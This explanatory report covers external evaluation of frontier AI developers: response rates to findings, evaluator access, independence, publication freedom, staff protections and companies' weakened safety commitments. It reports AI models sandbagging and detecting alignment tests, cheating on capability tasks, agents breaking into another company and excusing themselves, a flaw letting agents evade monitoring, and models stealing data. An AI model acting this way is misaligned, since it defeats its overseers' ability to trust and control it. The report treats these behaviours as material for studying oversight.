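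On the other hand, a developer that has fixed a problem found by a respected tester can present itself as both open and competent, and system cards are an obvious place to do so. The figure could therefore be almost anywhere between 14% and 100%, and there is no good public evidence for a more specific one. I would be surprised by either extreme.

Even if 57% of the findings of significant risk had received an adequate response, 77 would not have. A regulator might worry more about that number than the percentage, since one serious unfixed flaw can matter more than many that companies have fixed.

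Some of the 154 findings without a documented response may not have needed a new one. A tester might report that a model has dangerous biological knowledge after the developer has already detected this and added safeguards, or report a problem in a model that is about to be withdrawn. Excluding such cases would make much less difference than allowing for undocumented fixes. If a third of the 154 (51 findings) needed no response, the share of findings with a documented response would rise only from 14% to 20% (25 of 128).

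The age of a finding could matter too. A company had less than four months to respond publicly to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out. It had years to respond to findings from 2023, but the model may have become unavailable before the company wrote anything about it.

### Findings missing from the count

The study could include only findings that evaluators had published. Testers whom a developer invites in before release can report a problem privately, and the developer can fix it without the finding or the fix ever becoming public. If this is common, the study leaves out the cases in which companies are most likely to respond.

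Missing findings can also bias the published sample in the opposite direction, making companies look more responsive than they are. Some agreements between developers and evaluators contain an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that such a clause may encourage companies to take part but also lets them keep adverse findings private, so the public learns only that a review took place. A company that withholds a finding could easily have ignored it too. Without knowing how many findings are missing for each reason, we can't say which bias is larger.

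How a developer responds probably also depends on its relationship with the tester. *FLARE-AI (2026)*, a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes outside testers contracted by the developer from fully independent researchers. Independent researchers are more numerous, cover more kinds of problem and can react quickly to new ones, but they often have no contact at the company who is expecting their results. Of the 15 evaluations on METR's list of model reports, 12 were partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all tested Chinese models, from DeepSeek and, in one case, also Qwen. A developer that didn't ask for a test is under less pressure to respond to it, and may not even read the report.

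If the response rate was higher for partnerships, the 86% would partly reflect a lack of communication, which is easier to fix than a lack of willingness. A developer could provide a contact for outside findings and publish a list of those it had received, accepted, rejected or fixed. It could withhold the technical details until the problem was fixed, as software companies commonly do.

### Whether the fixes work

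A documented response doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. Any of the 25 companies' responses in the study could have failed, or blocked one version of an attack but not the next. Undocumented responses are no more reliable, and outsiders are less likely to notice when they fail. The 14% figure could therefore overstate how many problems companies solved and understate how many they tried to solve.

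Repeating the original test is the most direct way to find out whether a developer has fixed a problem. If an attack that worked on half of attempts now works on 1%, the system has improved, even if the company hasn't said so. Repeat tests would also reveal some of the unannounced fixes that the Belfer researchers couldn't count. They would not always identify the cause, since newer models may become safer for reasons unrelated to the finding. Testers would also need to keep their tests and have access to each new version. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the settings in which it was tested, so a better score on the same test could overstate the improvement.

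Governments rarely made a developer respond. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had publicly taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. In the other 39, the company could decide whether to change anything.

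## What makes an outside evaluation independent and thorough enough to rely on?

Outside testers can give a reliable account of an AI system if they see enough of it, have time to study it and choose their own questions. They also need income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer, freedom to publish unfavorable results, and contact with staff who can talk to them without risking their jobs. More than 100 researchers and evaluators asked for similar terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October 2026, comes closer to these conditions than the agreements OpenAI signed in November, but neither company meets all of them.

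### Access to the system

Developers can give outside evaluators access ranging from an ordinary customer account to working space in the developer's office. Each row of this table includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | How the system treats customers, and whether its safeguards stop a given attack | What the model could do without those safeguards |
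| A version without refusal training or filters | Dangerous abilities | Whether the model behaves differently because it suspects a test |
| Written reasoning and unreleased versions | Signs that the model suspects a test, and when a bad habit appeared | Why the habit appeared |
| Training data, rewards and the model's internal workings | Whether training encouraged the habit | How staff use the model, and whether anyone responds to warnings |
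| Internal monitoring, incident records and staff | Whether the company's controls work in practice | Whatever the company leaves out of the records |

An example in OpenAI's playbook for evaluators shows what a model's written reasoning adds to its answers. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control versions. The answers alone would have been too reassuring, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently outside one.

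Until recently, outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company's own staff are using a model, and depend on factors such as whether the company monitors every internal use. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The incident still supports that conclusion, because an unreleased model was responsible for most of the agents' activity.

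METR and Redwood Research tried the deepest level of access at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. No amount of questioning a model could have revealed that vulnerability.

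How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator testing the start-up's travel agent needs only the finished product and dummy accounts, and would gain little from the training data. Testing whether a company would notice its own agents misbehaving requires the access described in the bottom row of the table.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

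- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. This was the best current practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
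- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted as they examine the company's systems, processes and risks.
- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

If a company showed its auditors a better monitoring system than the one it runs, an AAL-1 auditor would probably have to take the company's word that the two were the same, while an AAL-4 auditor would have a way to detect the switch. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

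The levels apply to the audit rather than the company, so an AAL-2 audit could give very strong grounds for thinking a developer is careless. METR's work inside Anthropic is probably close to AAL-2, because METR's staff can check many of the company's statements against its internal records.

### Secrets and private data

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Some of the information is a trade secret, and some belongs to other people, such as customers' private conversations with a chatbot. Most evaluators also work with several developers, and CNA says AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

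Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and pass on a summary. Privacy-preserving software could also let evaluators study a model's internal workings without holding a copy, by running their analysis on the company's computers and returning only the results.

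These methods suit narrow questions better than open-ended investigation. Evaluators who can't see the originals can't easily check an AI summary, and the AI analyst in the Hugging Face investigation accepted the agents' excuses too readily. Software that returns only agreed results won't reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, such as the gaps the Hugging Face investigators noticed in their data.

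Model architecture, meaning a model's internal design, is the most difficult case because the same design can be a company's most valuable secret and the reason its models have become harder to monitor. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had warned colleagues that new architectures could make AI systems harder to understand or control, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic normally keeps architecture from METR because of the risk of leaks. It generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

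### Time and people

Testers who have only two or three weeks, as most of those who tested GPT-5.5 did, may underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower limit.

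Testers also need time to read what the model did. METR estimates a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a horizon of about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes and excluded those achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Embedded evaluators have more time but much more to read. Anthropic has given employee-level access to six people from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This is a good reason not to treat METR's findings as a verdict on the whole company, but it's a weaker objection to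 a study of one subject, such as METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. For that report, METR used about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviews with its staff.

Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of even a thorough evaluation can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would repeat deep reviews periodically, investigate after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

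### Who chooses the questions

A developer can influence the result of an evaluation by deciding what outsiders may examine. For example, the Hugging Face investigators' agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

Under its November agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage quoted by Zvi, that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

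Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's own safety claims. Apollo's project at OpenAI will assess four such claims, including that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A definite claim makes it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result as irrelevant, but a company can avoid making claims it expects to fail. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, which should at least make the omissions visible.

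Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to define their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. Developers can still give useful advice on method, because they know how to get the best performance from their models. For example, OpenAI's request for a baseline in Codex will tend to make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous. The company's advice on safeguards needs more scrutiny. OpenAI warns that testers with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a weakness is, which may be true, but the company benefits if testers stop early.

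### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' independence comes from pollution control. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

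The researchers put 233 randomly chosen factories into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, presumably because those factories could no longer count on a favourable report.

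The experiment shows how badly an audit can fail when the company being audited hires the auditor. The factories did not need to openly tie payment to a good result, because they could hire someone else the next year. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want a rule against paying for particular findings, but that would probably not have solved this problem. Their request for funding that continues after an unflattering report comes closer to solving it.

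The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and repeat measurements together, so the results don't show which mattered most. The size of the effect is also no guide to how biased AI evaluations are. Particulate pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit, so a second technician can show that a reading was false. Few AI risks have a comparable measure, and a biased evaluator could be lenient without falsifying anything, by asking easy questions or writing a mild summary. Gujarat also had a regulator to receive the reports and enough auditors to assign at random. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk, and random assignment might give that work to a specialist in testing for deception.

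Some parts of the system would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund without choosing who receives the money, and another evaluator could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests. Anthropic has endorsed something like the first idea. According to CNBC (2026), it pays Accenture directly for evaluation work by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, but wrote on its blog that in the long term funding should come from "pooled or government sources".

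METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepts access and free tokens from companies, and a developer could withdraw both if it disliked the findings. The developer also decides whether to invite METR at all. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

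Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit work, in either direction, because a possible job can influence someone as much as a fee can.

### Freedom to publish

Evaluators have often needed a developer's permission to report findings from tests before a release. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI's terms let outsiders publish freely if they independently tested a released model. Evaluators who tested a model before release worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval to publish their results.

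The summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI was also restrictive. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Redactions can weaken a report without changing its conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR's finding in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish this result even though it was inconvenient for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower development. But Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say about its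 more detailed estimates, so outsiders have less evidence with which to check the result.

Evaluators can partly solve the problem of redacted reports by assessing the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its staff read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers still couldn't see the removed text, but they had an outsider's opinion on whether removing it was reasonable.

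The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow only time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property will be the hardest of these to define. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, cites a person familiar with the negotiations who said that information companies consider crucial property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A company that interprets intellectual property broadly could redact much of the evidence for an unwelcome finding without redacting the finding itself.

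### Staff who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell evaluators which records to ask for and which official explanations to doubt, but they may have a lot to lose. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that people who broke broad confidentiality agreements risked losing their shares. In 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and a promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after official channels had failed.

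The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals began in early October 2026, when the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. A week before the firings, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with that person on the app Signal.

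Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was told this verbally, received nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI says all three fired researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

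The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not published the details of its investigation, and the former employees have an interest in being believed. Evaluators have a problem in either case. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, staff may now avoid even conversations that OpenAI would permit.

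Clear written rules on what employees may tell outside assessors would help both sides, and it matters whether those rules allow or restrict communication by default. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR unless it belongs to one of a few barred categories, so they can usually work out for themselves what they may say. OpenAI has given its assessors lists of approved employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. An employee with a concern about a manager might not want the company to know about that conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

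Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and let them speak candidly with staff one-to-one. They did not explicitly ask companies to protect the staff, which looks like a gap after the October dismissals.

### Two views of a good evaluation

The letter's signatories and the AI industry emphasise different things. The signatories mostly want to limit developers' power over evaluators. They say companies shouldn't own evaluation organisations or have other significant business with them, and should embed several organisations with different expertise. They also say evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, direct contact with the company's board, and control over what they write.

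The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as something its members use "where appropriate". It considers outsiders particularly valuable when a model is approaching a dangerous threshold or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge. It also notes that members often differ in their objectives and approaches. Under this view, the developer decides when outside testing is worthwhile.

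OpenAI's May 2026 playbook addresses the separate problem of how to get a valid result. It advises evaluators to state the exact claim they are testing, describe the scaffold and budget, and check whether the model cheated, refused tasks, had seen the answers before or underperformed on purpose. It doesn't discuss payment, independence or freedom to publish.

The two sets of recommendations are mostly compatible, and a reliable evaluation needs to follow both. An independent organisation that uses a weak scaffold may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless, and even an excellent test is little use to the public if the developer can suppress the results. The main disagreement is over who decides what to test, when to test it and what to publish.

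Both groups also have interests in the outcome. People from METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed the letter in a personal capacity, but their organisations would benefit from wider access and secure funding. Developers would benefit from keeping outside testing optional. The Gujarat results give some reason to favour the signatories' view on independence, and OpenAI's examples of misleading scores are a good reason to follow its advice on method.

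### Current arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Anthropic began with METR. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each project |
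| People and time | Six METR staff with company hardware and office space | Six Apollo staff for four months; six weeks for Transluce |
| Questions | Risks, incidents and company practices | A scope agreed with OpenAI for each project |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Apollo can publish, but OpenAI can redact evidence; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
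| Using what staff say | Staff may share anything outside the barred categories | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing it |

Zvi quotes the OpenAI agreements at length and argues that they fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It presents the projects as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September.

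The projects can be useful despite their narrow scope. If Apollo finds that training rewarded a model for evading controls, OpenAI will have something specific to fix. OpenAI has also agreed not to demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. A more serious gap is that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, as Zvi points out.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI resembles consultancy. Its researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer complicates Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI.

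METR's terms at Anthropic are better on almost every point, but they don't apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the developers they assess and that it has given METR "employee-like access". NDTV describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review.

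## Why require safety policies and outside testing?

The main argument for requiring safety policies and outside testing is that developers bear only part of the harm their systems could do, and outsiders can't see how carefully they tested. A careful developer may gain little from its caution and lose business to a less careful rival. Supporters add that companies have weakened their voluntary promises, and that other dangerous industries don't rely on promises alone. Opponents worry about the cost to small firms, slower releases and laws based on unreliable tests. Some of the people most afraid of AI also object, because they think outside evaluation leaves the public to prove a system is dangerous.

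### What buyers and regulators can't see

Developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. They therefore largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A business comparing two browser agents usually can't tell which one its maker tested against hidden instructions in web pages. The business has no reason to pay more for the better-tested agent, so the careful developer can't recover the cost of testing. Economists describe the same problem with used cars, where the owner of a good car can't get a fair price because buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

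The public also depends on companies to report their own failures, and nothing guarantees that they will disclose future ones. A commentary in Fortune (2026) described two incidents, undetected at the time, in which AI models stole data and planted malware.

Market pressure has not been enough to make AI agent developers disclose their safety results. More than half of the safety entries in the 2025 agent index were blank, although people use these products widely. One objection to requirements is that companies with good results can publish them, and buyers would then learn to distrust companies that publish nothing, until even mediocre companies had to disclose theirs. Even if that happened, buyers would still need to be able to check what companies publish.

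A duty to publish test results would help, but Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency isn't enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The case for relying on transparency is stronger for business software, because a large customer, unlike someone buying a consumer product, can ask to see a confidential test report before signing a contract.

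### Harm to people who aren't customers

Customers can pressure a company to make a product safe when it might hurt them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of UL, an American laboratory that manufacturers pay to test their consumer products. The arrangement works despite the apparent conflict of interest because buyers want products that won't injure them. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never agreed to it. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer rather than the customer who paid for the agent.

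An invented example shows how this affects a developer's decision. An outside test costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise do $200 million of harm. The developer fixes whatever the test finds. The developer would bear 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

| | Developer | Society, including the developer |
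|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $1 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net result | $1 million loss | $8 million gain |

The developer skips the test even if its managers are honest and have estimated every number correctly. More generally, let *p* be the chance of catching the fault, *H* the harm, *s* the developer's share of the harm and *C* the cost of the test. The test benefits society whenever *pH* is greater than *C*, but it benefits the developer only if *spH* is greater than *C*.

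Opponents can reply that the law should raise *s* instead of requiring tests. If courts made the developer pay more than 20% of the harm, it would buy the test for its own benefit, and no official would have to decide which tests are useful. But victims would have to show which system harmed them, often without access to the developer's logs. A company also can't pay more than it is worth. A start-up worth $5 million could cover only 2.5% of a $200 million loss, so the threat of a judgment above $5 million wouldn't make it more careful.

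Insurance could partly solve this, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand good tests. According to AI Frontiers, UL built its reputation while it answered to the insurers who paid for its mistakes. But insurers may not want to cover AI. Some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

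By the same arithmetic, a requirement would be a mistake if the test had only a 0.5% chance of catching the fault, because it would cost $2 million and prevent $1 million of expected harm. It would also be a waste if developers ignored the results. The Belfer Center study documented an adequate company response to only 14% of significant findings. If developers fixed 14% of the faults that testers found, the test would prevent $1.4 million of expected harm. The true share is probably higher because some fixes are unannounced, but it would have to be above 20% for this test to be worth its price.

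### Competition between developers

Suppose the test also takes a month, during which the developer loses $5 million in profit to a rival that skips testing. Testing now leaves the developer $6 million worse off instead of $1 million. If both companies had to test, neither could gain an advantage by skipping it, and the loss would fall back to $1 million. A company might therefore support a rule requiring both to test, even if it wouldn't test while its rival didn't.

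OpenAI has made a similar argument. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that pausing the training of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman and Brockman did not say how the shared standards would be enforced or what governments would do.

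Safety measures can require substantial extra computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The best evidence against requiring safety policies and outside testing is that companies have recently held back without being required to. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused internal training, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced safety requirements that slow its releases. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and told reporters that a safety incident was not the reason.

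These decisions show that developers can exercise restraint despite competition. But OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company, and both developers are market leaders that can probably wait longer than smaller rivals. Each could also decide for itself when to resume. Their support for common rules deserves some caution too, since rules that are expensive to follow could protect large companies from new competitors.

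### How companies weakened their promises to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, points out that this promise always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the policy's second version, Anthropic broadened it to cover a rival about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

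OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, saying in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would manage that risk through other measures, such as limits on political campaigning. Fortune (2025) described this as replacing mandatory tests for disinformation risks with voluntary ones.

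Anthropic made a larger change with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits itself to delaying development in only two situations. Both concern a model powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
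- **All its competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

If even one competitor has such a model and weak safeguards, neither commitment applies, and Anthropic can continue. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

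- The total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace.
- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before those studies finished.
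- Governments had put competitiveness and economic growth first.
- One company can't provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had described the highest of their security levels as "currently not possible".

According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause.

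Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new disclosures, including a published risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it grades itself on. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model as powerful as those described above and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since late April, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewer.

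The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, with some citing what competitors might do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they would support a wider slowdown or pause, but it would begin only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of them had said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

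Opinion on Anthropic's change is divided. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, but came to think that an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding comparable disclosure.

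Both views suggest a need for regulation. If critics are right, companies can't be trusted to bind themselves, and if Anthropic is right, a responsible company can't safely do so unless its rivals do too. Williams and Freund argue that, by Anthropic's logic, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic wrote that third parties should probably oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

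An opponent could object that a law written in 2023 would have made Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds permanent. This is a good argument against putting detailed thresholds in a law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to have a policy, explain any changes and let outsiders check whether they follow it.

### Drugs, aircraft, nuclear plants and finance

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond to findings more consistently if evaluators had formal arrangements for access, repairs, verification and follow-up, as these industries do. In the United States, checkers in other industries work like this:

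| Industry | Who does the checking | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company runs trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them | Refuse approval |
| Aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates some work to manufacturers' staff | Refuse certification or ground aircraft |
| Nuclear power | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has inspectors at the plants | Order a plant to shut down |
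| Company accounts | Accountants whom the company hires, under a board that inspects their work | Decline to approve the accounts |
| Bonds | Rating agencies, which the seller usually pays | Give a low rating |
| Frontier AI | Mostly evaluators whom the developer invites | Report findings, within the terms of the agreement |

The US tightened its drug rules after disasters. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people. According to Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*, a newsletter from an evaluation firm, the company had tested the medicine's appearance, fragrance and flavour but not its safety. The next year, Congress required companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it. Since 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in Europe, companies have also had to prove that their drugs work.

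Official oversight can still fail if the evaluator depends on the company. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, gives the example of bond ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants AI companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund.

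The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that a regulator with the power to refuse approval can also depend too much on a company. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation later criticised the conflicts of interest in the certification arrangement.

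The main objection to these comparisons is that an AI model isn't much like a drug. Approval works best when a regulator can measure the risk, see what the company is doing and stop it from going ahead without permission. Unlike a drug, which has a fixed formula and an intended use, a general-purpose model has countless uses, may change after release and can do harm inside the company before there is any product to approve.

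These differences weaken the case for copying drug approval, but they make other kinds of oversight look more useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power and in food and drug manufacturing. Such inspectors could see how an AI developer uses a model internally. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" similar to the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation for poor work, giving auditors a reason to resist pressure from the companies that hire them.

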